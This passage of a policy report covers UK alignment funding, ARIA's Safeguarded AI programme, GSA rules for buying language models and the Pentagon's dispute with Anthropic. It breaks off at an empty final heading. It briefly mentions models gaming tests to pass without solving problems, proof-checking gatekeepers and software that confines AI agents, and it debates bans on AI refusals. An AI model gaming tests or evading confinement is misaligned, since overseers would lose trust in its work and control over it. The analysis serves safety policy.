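The public contributors are AISI, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main research funder) and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also takes part. The companies are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The rest are philanthropies and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

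OpenAI's contribution is the only individual one with a published amount, £5.6 million (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That is 21 percent of the fund and about 0.06 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025. Without the other amounts, nobody outside the coalition can calculate how much private money each pound of public money attracted.

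Some of the partners' money may not be extra either. ARIA and UK Research and Innovation spend British public money that might have gone to similar research anyway. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two researchers won awards, reported that Canada's share goes through the country's own research programme. Canada might have funded those projects anyway. OpenAI might have given £5.6 million to outside researchers without AISI, but it would have had to find and assess them itself, and AISI had already collected 800 proposals.

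Partners also gain some say over the research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The trade publication Capacity carried responses to the announcement, including one from Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, and reported warnings about relying too heavily on international technology companies. Civo competes with two of the donors, but the concern is reasonable because a developer might prefer research that improves its products to research that shows they are unsafe. There is no public evidence that this happened here.

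### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme began in 2024 with a more specific goal. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work on systems such as power grids, with a mathematical guarantee about its effects. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let the system act only if the proposal came with a proof that it met a safety requirement.

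This needs a mathematical model of the grid, a precise requirement and a proof that a computer can check. The requirement might limit how much more likely a blackout is with the AI system than without it. One kind of proof gives every possible state of the grid a danger score that is never below 0 and is at least 1 in any blackout. It then shows that, from any state, the AI system's next action will not raise the score on average. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance that it ever has a blackout is therefore at most 0.1 percent. If the chance were 0.5 percent, those blackouts alone would raise the average score to at least 0.005, which the proof rules out.

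Finding a suitable score may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. An AI system can therefore do the search without anyone having to trust it, because a small, separate program checks the result. But the guarantee applies only to the mathematical model. If the model leaves out the effect of a heatwave on power lines, the real risk of a blackout could be much higher.

ARIA planned three areas of work:

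- Theory and software tools. The first call offered £3.5 million for theory, according to ARIA (2024), and a later one offered £14.2 million for software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).
- Machine learning. ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant to one organisation, which would train AI systems to use the tools.
- Applications. Nine teams began early work on uses in safety-critical settings, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes.

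### How the programme changed

| Date | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Cancels the £18 million machine-learning grant and moves the money to tools | AI companies would probably develop the capabilities anyway |
| Early 2026 | Drops the second call for physical applications and turns to cybersecurity | AI was advancing faster than expected, and risky models were openly available |
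| May 2026 | Publishes a new plan centred on society's resilience to AI | International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely |
| By November 2026 | Backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million | To test whether AI can help prove that widely used software is secure |

Dalrymple explained the first change in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team, because a dedicated group now seemed much less valuable. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did.

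The spending-limit argument does not seem to explain the cancellation. The £18 million was about what Anthropic spent on computing in 29 hours in 2025, but a larger budget would not have solved the problem Dalrymple described. If companies were going to develop these capabilities anyway, a grant of any size would have added almost nothing. It was probably better to move the money to tools that companies were less likely to build.

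The second change was to let the nine early application projects finish but give most of them no further money. The team on one project had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA made this change because another assumption had failed. It had thought that developers might not openly release the riskiest general-purpose models, in which case a system with a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use powerful AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of AI progress had proved that assumption wrong.

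Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him. Her new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, drops the goal of an early international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. That goal depended on governments and companies agreeing, which a research budget could encourage but not buy. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

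Proving things about software is an old idea, but it has been too expensive for most uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity projects, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs much cheaper. In a recent test, commercial language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language designed for such proofs, but only 27 percent in another.

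Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets its specification. An independent "red team" then attacks it for a week, and the teams use the last week to study the results and choose the next target. The attacks matter because the proof covers only what is in the specification, which may not rule out every way of breaking in.

Some of these projects still concern AI systems directly, such as software that confines AI agents. Others protect ordinary programs, including code on Android phones. This second group is AI safety research only in the broad sense, and it departs from the original goal of guaranteeing what an AI system will do.

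### Which of the money is procurement

| Money | Amount | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Grants |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Grants |
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | 20 projects | Grants |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity teams | £2.5–3.5 million per project planned | Grants |
| Safeguarded AI, red team | £2–3 million planned | Purchase of a service |
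| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme | £180 million | Research contracts, mostly unrelated to safety |

The red team's work counts as a purchase because it is a service with deliverables and acceptance criteria set in advance. It costs ARIA £2–3 million, or 3 to 5 percent of Safeguarded AI's budget. The machine-learning award would have been another grant.

AISI and ARIA fund research through grants, but research contracts would give them little more control over its direction. AISI pays its grantees monthly, after they report on agreed milestones, and ARIA must approve each cybersecurity team's target before every cycle. ARIA's grantees own the software they write but must publish their specifications and proofs. If they take no steps to sell or deploy the software within a year of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require them to release it.

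Britain buys AI research on a larger scale for purposes other than alignment. The first two contracts under the £180 million programme went to Arondite, for running AI across military systems, and Doubleword, for making the government's AI computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The companies keep the intellectual property, and the government becomes an early customer. The planned purchase of AI chips is meant to get better hardware.

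### Whether researchers changed subject

A grant can pay a researcher to take up a new problem, to do more of the same work, or to describe the same work in new words. Only the first two add safety research, but a funder may struggle to tell them from the third. According to AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur", but every applicant has a reason to claim this about their own proposal.

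The Alignment Project's examples give mixed evidence that its funding redirects research. LawZero exists to develop safer AI, so its grant paid for more work in the same direction. Bergemann and Morris are known for economic theory, and applying it to the control of AI looks like a change of subject for them. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that her project will test. Using the method to steer models towards safer outcomes is new, but the project will also examine whether it improves performance, which AI companies would want to know anyway.

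ARIA lists 22 theory projects under Safeguarded AI. Eight have titles that mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. Most of the others sound like ordinary work in mathematics or computer science, such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". Titles are weak evidence of a project's relevance to AI, because ARIA wanted general mathematics that it could later apply to AI. At least two project leaders, Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, had published together on proofs about neural networks in 2021, well before the programme. ARIA probably helped them do more of this work and brought them together with mathematicians who had not worked on AI.

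The amount of alignment research the fund adds depends on how much of the work it pays for is new. If a year of one researcher's work costs £150,000 with overheads, £27 million pays for 180 years of work. If a third of that would have been alignment research anyway and another third is existing work under a new name, the fund adds 60 years of alignment research.

AISI could learn more by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. If many of them went on to study alignment without the money, the grants added less than they seem to, although the competition itself may have interested some of them in the subject. The groups of funded and rejected applicants are too small for a comparison as precise as the one economists made at the Air Force, but AISI could simply read what both groups published, without needing patents or sales figures.

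For now, the applications are the best sign that a small fund can influence a small field. The £27 million is about $36 million, or 29 percent of the rough estimate of $125 million a year in public funding for safety research, though grantees may spend it over several years and some of the money is private. Funding all 800 proposals at the average grant size would have cost £360 million. Many were probably weak or only loosely related to alignment, but researchers still wanted far more money than the fund had.

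### Models, computing and people

More money would not necessarily give researchers the access they need from AI companies. A grant can pay for using a commercial model, but the developer decides whether outsiders can examine its weights or change how it is trained. Researchers with a new training method usually have to try it on a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

AISI's priority access to leading models gives it an advantage over most universities, but that access depends on cooperation. In October 2026 it was testing the latest models after working with their developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That autumn's Budget promised AISI another £120 million, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a separate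 biosecurity initiative. The full £200 million would be more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project, although providing the credits and access may cost the companies much less.

Computing is easier to buy, but alignment researchers get little of it by industry standards. AWS offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*. Shared equally, the full amount would be £83,000 per project, enough for about 42,000 hours on an AI chip at an assumed £2 an hour. Start-ups in the government's Sovereign AI scheme can get up to 1 million hours each, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Theorists may need hardly any computing, but the smaller allocation would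 limit anyone who wants to train large models.

ARIA allows its cybersecurity teams much more, up to about £200,000 per eight-week cycle, though each team has only two to four people. Over seven cycles that comes to about £1.4 million, roughly half of a typical project's budget.

Good researchers are harder to add quickly. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This gives the government expertise, but hiring a safety researcher from a company adds to the total amount of research only if the company finds a replacement. Some researchers also hold roles in several projects. Bengio, for example, founded LawZero, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and was scientific director of Safeguarded AI. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the Alignment Project's full proposals, but reviewers with no connection to the applicants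 are hard to find in such a small field.

AISI tried to get more proposals worth funding by inviting applications from people new to alignment and giving shortlisted applicants about four weeks with one of its researchers to improve their proposals. This support takes staff time, so a fund ten times larger would need many more advisers.

Taxpayers may want the jobs at home even though safe AI benefits people everywhere, and that political pressure can narrow the choice of suppliers. ARIA normally requires more than half of a cybersecurity project's costs and working time to be in Britain. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers investigated the whole agency and questioned whether its awards to US firms benefited Britain. ARIA replied that over 80 percent of its funding went to British-based teams. The Alignment Project could fund work abroad,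 and its first grants went to eight countries.

### Whether AI companies will use the research

The case for public funding is that companies underinvest in safety and that outsiders may notice what a company's own staff miss. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. Publicly funded researchers can also work on an unpopular idea for several years without a product to show for it.

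The main objection is that AI companies decide what goes into their models. A grantee may find a better way to train a model, but developers can ignore it if it is expensive or makes the model less useful. They also do most of the research that affects their next release, and their budgets are growing quickly. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asks whether spending on safety can keep up with the industry. At £27 million, the Alignment Project can't match the industry's spending. It could still matter if it produced a method that developers wanted and had not found themselves.

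Dalrymple hopes companies will adopt ARIA's tools because they need difficult tasks for training new models. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find a way to pass without solving the problem. A proof checker is much harder to fool, because the code has to be correct in every case the specification covers. Companies may well use such tools, but partly because the tools would make models better at mathematics and programming. They have less reason to adopt a safety method that only adds cost.

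ARIA's turn to cybersecurity partly avoids this problem. If a team proves that a firewall blocks a certain kind of attack, a power company can install that firewall without an AI developer's permission. Most of the Alignment Project's research, by contrast, depends on AI developers choosing to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to the fund, so their staff may follow its results more closely, but their contributions do not oblige them to use the research.

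## What AI purchasing rules require of suppliers

Unlike a grant, which can pay for a safety method but not require its use, a purchase contract can make an AI company use the method, at least in the product the government buys. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) issued a standard clause for contracts that supply large language models to the US government. Most of its terms protect government data. Suppliers can probably meet the few safety terms without much new research, although the government's right to run its own tests and suspend a model could lead to some research.

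Purchasing rules can also weaken safety. GSA's first draft would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of a supplier's own policies. Critics thought this would remove safeguards, and GSA dropped the term after companies objected.

### How GSA's clause changed

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It meant to add the draft to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. Companies would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place in the catalogue, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

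Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA published a revised draft of the policy in June and received more than 75 comments over the summer. It issued the final text on 28 September and made it mandatory for new solicitations from 19 October. GSA used a class deviation, which changes the rules for a category of contracts before formal rulemaking.

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the first two versions, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the last two. These are the main differences:

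| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses under the contract | Language models that process government data | Language models that are a material feature of the purchase and handle government data directly |
| Refusals | None based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No ban |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral | System must be truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
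| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, even if only suspected | Same deadline, for incidents at any company handling government data | Same deadline, for incidents that affect the model and may affect government data |
| Weaker safeguards | Notify within seven days | Seven days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | Seven days |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

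The narrower scope exempts a consultancy that uses a chatbot only for its own paperwork. It also excludes AI other than language models, such as the biometric system whose failure rates US Customs and Border Protection could not explain.

*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows GSA to add the clause to existing contracts but calls for "appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return. A government that wants a safety term therefore has a reason to ask for it before signing the contract.

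### The ban on refusals

The March draft would have barred an AI system from refusing to produce an output or an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It would also have given agencies a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman connects the ban to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon had demanded "any lawful use" of the company's model.

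There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Suppose an agency asks a model to summarise extremist propaganda for an investigation, and the model refuses because its developer has told it to avoid the subject. The agency has paid for a tool that cannot do a lawful job, and a private company has in effect decided what the agency may study. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) describes the government's aim as getting what it pays for, without interference from a supplier's commercial or political worries.

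Baker Botts read the draft as prohibiting suppliers from keeping any safety restrictions. Ward & Berry, another law firm, pointed out in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that developers build many safeguards into a model during training. Removing those safeguards without changing how the model works in other ways is hard, so an agency might end up with a system that is more obedient but less reliable.

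But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. It therefore applied most clearly to restrictions outside the model, such as terms of use and filters that block certain requests. A supplier could switch off a filter on the government's copy at little cost and leave it on for everyone else, so most of the harm from the ban would probably have been within government.

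The exemption might have encouraged some developers to put safeguards into the weights, where the ban would not apply. That would change their products and might also give them a reason to research safeguards that are hard to remove. However, the draft did not define "discretionary policies", so developers could not be sure that it allowed refusals learned in training.

Accounts of the June revision conflict. Mondaq's article lists the "no refusals" requirement among the terms that remained, while Jenner & Block reports that GSA removed both that requirement and the "any lawful purpose" licence. Jenner & Block is more likely to be right. It cites the replacement paragraph, which limits the licence to the contract's purposes and to commercially available features, and Will's detailed account of the September clause doesn't mention a "no refusals" requirement. A supplier can therefore sell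 the government the same cautious model it sells to other customers.

### Neutrality and accuracy

The neutrality terms came from a July 2025 order by President Trump, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them how to apply the order. GSA was already promoting the policy when it added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its catalogue that August. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing service, said the agency wanted models that put truth and accuracy ahead of ideological agendas, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

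The March draft required systems to give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty, and to avoid favouring "ideological dogmas", for which it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. The second requirement is mainly political, but safety researchers also work on the first, because a model that does not indicate its uncertainty can mislead the people who rely on it.

In June GSA made the duty stricter by requiring suppliers to "ensure" that their systems followed the principles. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead, and the final text is close to that. Suppliers must now use reasonable efforts to make their models accurate, objective and able to acknowledge uncertainty. Most business customers want accurate models too, so the requirement probably adds little to what developers already do.

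Some of the political content remains. Suppliers must provide documents about their testing for the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*). A developer that does not know what the test measures may make its model avoid controversial subjects, which would address its lawyers' concerns without making the model safer.

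The March draft also reserved its heaviest penalty for breaches of the unbiased AI principles. A supplier that lost a contract for such a breach had to pay the reasonable costs of removing its system, while a supplier that weakened its safeguards faced no such charge. The September clause limits a supplier's liability for removal costs to 25 percent of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

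### Paperwork, product changes and research

Most of the September clause concerns data. Suppliers must keep government data separate from other customers' data, store it in approved places and delete it when the contract ends. They must also favour models that are built and run in the United States and protected from foreign control. Meeting these terms may take a lot of engineering and legal work, but little of it is AI safety research.

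Incident reporting is mostly an administrative requirement. The clause covers events that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, so a supplier has to report a break-in. If a chatbot gave an official dangerous advice about a medicine, the supplier would probably have nothing to report, because the data would be intact. The reports could still be useful to researchers if an AI agent corrupted government files without being told to, since that would affect the data's integrity.

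Another term requires a change to the product. Many language models now work in several steps, such as searching for documents and then reasoning about them. Suppliers must make a summary of the steps their systems record available to the government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, so they can comply by building a better log without working on the harder question of whether a model's account of its reasoning matches what produced the answer.

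The duty to report weaker safeguards is closer to safety work. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens its model's safety guardrails or behavioural limits. To know whether an update has done this, the supplier has to test the model before and after. But in the March and June drafts, the seven days began only when the supplier identified the change. A supplier that did not look for weaker safeguards would have had nothing to report, so the requirement worked best for developers that were already testing carefully. The March draft also required the notice to describe how the supplier had evaluated the change, which would at least have shown the government whether the supplier had done any testing.

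The contract term most likely to lead to research is the government's right to run its own automated tests, including safety tests. If a model fails, an agency can suspend it, and the supplier loses sales until the agency is satisfied. The supplier would only need to change its product if a fix were already known, but otherwise it would have to do research or give up the business. Whether this happens depends on what the government tests, since a test of accuracy on tax law questions will not cause anyone to study deception.

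Even when a supplier does new research, the ownership terms can keep other customers from benefiting. The March draft gave the government exclusive use of anything a supplier developed specifically for it, including a retrained model. A supplier that retrained a model for the government to fix a dangerous behaviour might have needed permission to give other customers the same fix. The September clause lets suppliers keep general improvements that do not derive from government data or reveal it. This should let suppliers share most safety improvements with other customers, but a fix derived from an agency's records could still belong to the government.

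The ban on training with government data involves a similar trade-off. Agencies' conversations with a model may contain useful examples of failures, but they may also contain tax records and medical histories. GSA understandably put privacy first and allows training only when the contract expressly permits it. As a result, suppliers will learn less about safety from one of their largest groups of users.

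### How a voluntary test can become compulsory

The GSA clause does not require developers to submit new models for testing before release. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for this. Officials would develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out requiring developers to obtain a licence.

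Tillipman argues that purchasing can make the testing compulsory anyway. Agencies often score competing bids and can give extra points to companies that have taken part in government testing. Suppose one company scores 86 out of 100 and another 84. If the agency adds five points to the second company's score because the government has tested its model, the second company wins by 89 to 86. The first company will probably volunteer for testing before it bids again. Once every serious bidder has volunteered, the extra points no longer give any of them an advantage, and the agency can make testing a minimum requirement with little resistance.

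The pressure is stronger when more profit is at stake. If the contract would earn the first company $20 million and testing raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, testing is worth $4 million to it.

According to Tillipman, the requirement spreads to companies that never sign a government contract. Many agencies buy AI through an integrator, which builds another company's model into its own product. If the integrator promises the government that the model has passed certain tests, it needs the developer to cooperate. The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI already applies to subcontractors at every level. A contractor that makes a false statement about compliance can also face a fraud claim with triple damages, so contractors have good reason to write government requirements into their supply agreements.

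The White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. The directive also covers contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor.

Tillipman cites two security schemes as precedents. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services. It began as OMB guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later gained a legal basis. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets security levels for defence contractors. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon now writes it into contracts that involve such information.

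Both schemes support her claim that preferences can become requirements. They also suggest that this can take a long time, since industry opposition narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. AI developers release important new models every few months, so a requirement that took a decade to introduce would come too late for many of them.

The schemes are weaker evidence that the requirement leads to research, because companies mainly have to adopt and document known security practices. AI developers also offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, which let them sell to agencies before finishing FedRAMP's lengthy process. This gave the government an approved place to run the models without requiring developers to change them.

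GSA's September clause requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors only if those subcontractors handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach in its comments, saying that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". But if an integrator runs a developer's model on the integrator's own computers, the developer may never handle the data, so the terms may not reach it. The rule is sensible for privacy but poor for model safety, because the developer is the one that can change the model.

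### What became of the testing framework

The government was already testing frontier models when the order came out. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had held agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. If these five companies were willing to let CAISI test their models without the order, compulsory testing would mostly affect companies that had not volunteered.

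The draft order offered 90 days of access, but the White House cut this to 30 after technology leaders objected and it cancelled a signing ceremony. Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would take part. About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order, although testing continued internally.

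The order set a 1 August deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework. The US government's work with Britain's AI Security Institute in October may have fallen under older agreements, so it is weak evidence that the order's framework was operating.

The loss of public reports matters for safety research because each developer sees only its own result and cannot learn from its competitors' failures, while outside researchers learn nothing. A developer could also receive the "covered" label without having done any work on safeguards, so the label is not a pass mark. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method, let approved outside assessors run the tests, and keep only threat details secret. Developers would then have a clearer target, and buyers outside government could ask for the same assessment, much as they asked for the accessibility documents that Section 508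 required.

### European and Californian terms

Europe's model clauses for AI purchases put more emphasis on preventing harm. A group of public buyers revised the clauses in 2025 with the European Commission's support, and using them is voluntary. One version covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit, and a lighter version covers other systems.

Under the high-risk version of the European clauses, the supplier must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. It must also keep records, allow audits, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Unlike GSA's clause, which requires a supplier to report weaker safeguards, the European clauses require it to have suitable safeguards from the start.

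The European terms are more likely to change a product before an agency starts using it. But they may not add much research, because they largely repeat duties that the EU's AI Act will impose on high-risk systems regardless of who buys them. They also focus on how a particular system is used, so the supplier of a tool for sorting benefit claims would look for errors and discrimination but would have little reason to study whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

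California's 2024 purchasing guidelines rely on disclosure. Bidders must say whether their product includes generative AI, and suppliers fill in a fact sheet about the system. Agencies must assess the risks before they buy. These rules can help an agency avoid an unsuitable product, but a supplier can often complete the fact sheet from documents it already has.

California's stronger safety rules apply to frontier developers whether or not the state buys anything from them. A 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain critical safety incidents, including some in which a developer loses control of a model. GSA's reporting term does not cover a loss of control that leaves government data untouched. A state purchase condition that repeated the California law would have no additional effect on frontier developers, because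 they already have to follow it.

### What buyers can check

Much of what an agency knows about a model comes from its supplier. GSA's clause lets a contractor use existing certifications and statements from subcontractors as evidence that it chose those subcontractors carefully, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). This saves small firms from paying for a new audit with each contract, but an agency may be reading a contractor's summary of a developer's account of its own tests.

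The contractor may not know much more than the agency does. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a company integrating a commercial model may depend on the developer to tell it about security incidents and changes to the model. The company must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours of actually learning about it, but this requirement does little good if the developer never discloses the problem.

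The government's own tests are a better check, and some of them should be cheap. Suppose an agency sends a model 1,000 requests that it ought to refuse, and the model wrongly answers 20. After an update, it wrongly answers 30. That is 50 percent more, but a gap of ten or more would appear by chance about one time in six even if the update had changed nothing. If the number rose from 200 to 300 out of 10,000 requests, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. An agency that ran the larger test after every update could catch a supplier that had failed to report weaker safeguards.

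Agencies would need help to write good requests and judge the answers. They can get it from CAISI, which agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for agencies to try out AI models. Under the March draft, GSA could keep its test questions secret. Jenner & Block notes that the June draft made one exception, requiring the government to reveal its tests if it penalised a supplier for bias. A similar exception for safety would help a developer understand what it had to fix, though the government would then need new questions for the next test.

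The larger gap is that testing the finished product does not show how it was developed. An agency can count how often a model answers a dangerous request, but the answers do not show whether the developer trained the model with a safer method, ignored warnings from its staff, or tested an earlier version that behaved worse. That information is in the developer's records. The March draft entitled the government only to existing commercial documents, so an agency that wanted more would have had to negotiate for it in a separate contract.

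## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its model Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of just buying from another company. The designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic forecast losses many times larger than the value of its Pentagon agreement, so the dispute is a good test of whether a government's power over a supplier depends on what it spends. But Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions, not for safety research.

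### From the agreement to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that these limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

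In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memo that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

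Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

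Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about new contract wording and said "we are very close here".

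### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product | Sabotage it, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add a function or "otherwise manipulate" it |
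| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliable supply. In a memo supporting the designations, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't wait for a supplier's permission mid-operation, so the Pentagon had good reason to want this settled in advance. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. The institute supported the government in the Washington case.

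The government dropped parts of the Pentagon's argument during the lawsuits. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government stopped claiming that it could. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might build its own moral and political judgments into a model before delivery.

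In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, because nothing suggested that the company would sabotage its own model. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The majority of the appeals court in Washington instead found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, according to the National Law Review. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the second law, even if the supplier means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law and should mean something similarly hostile. She warned that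 the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

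### How exclusion reaches other customers

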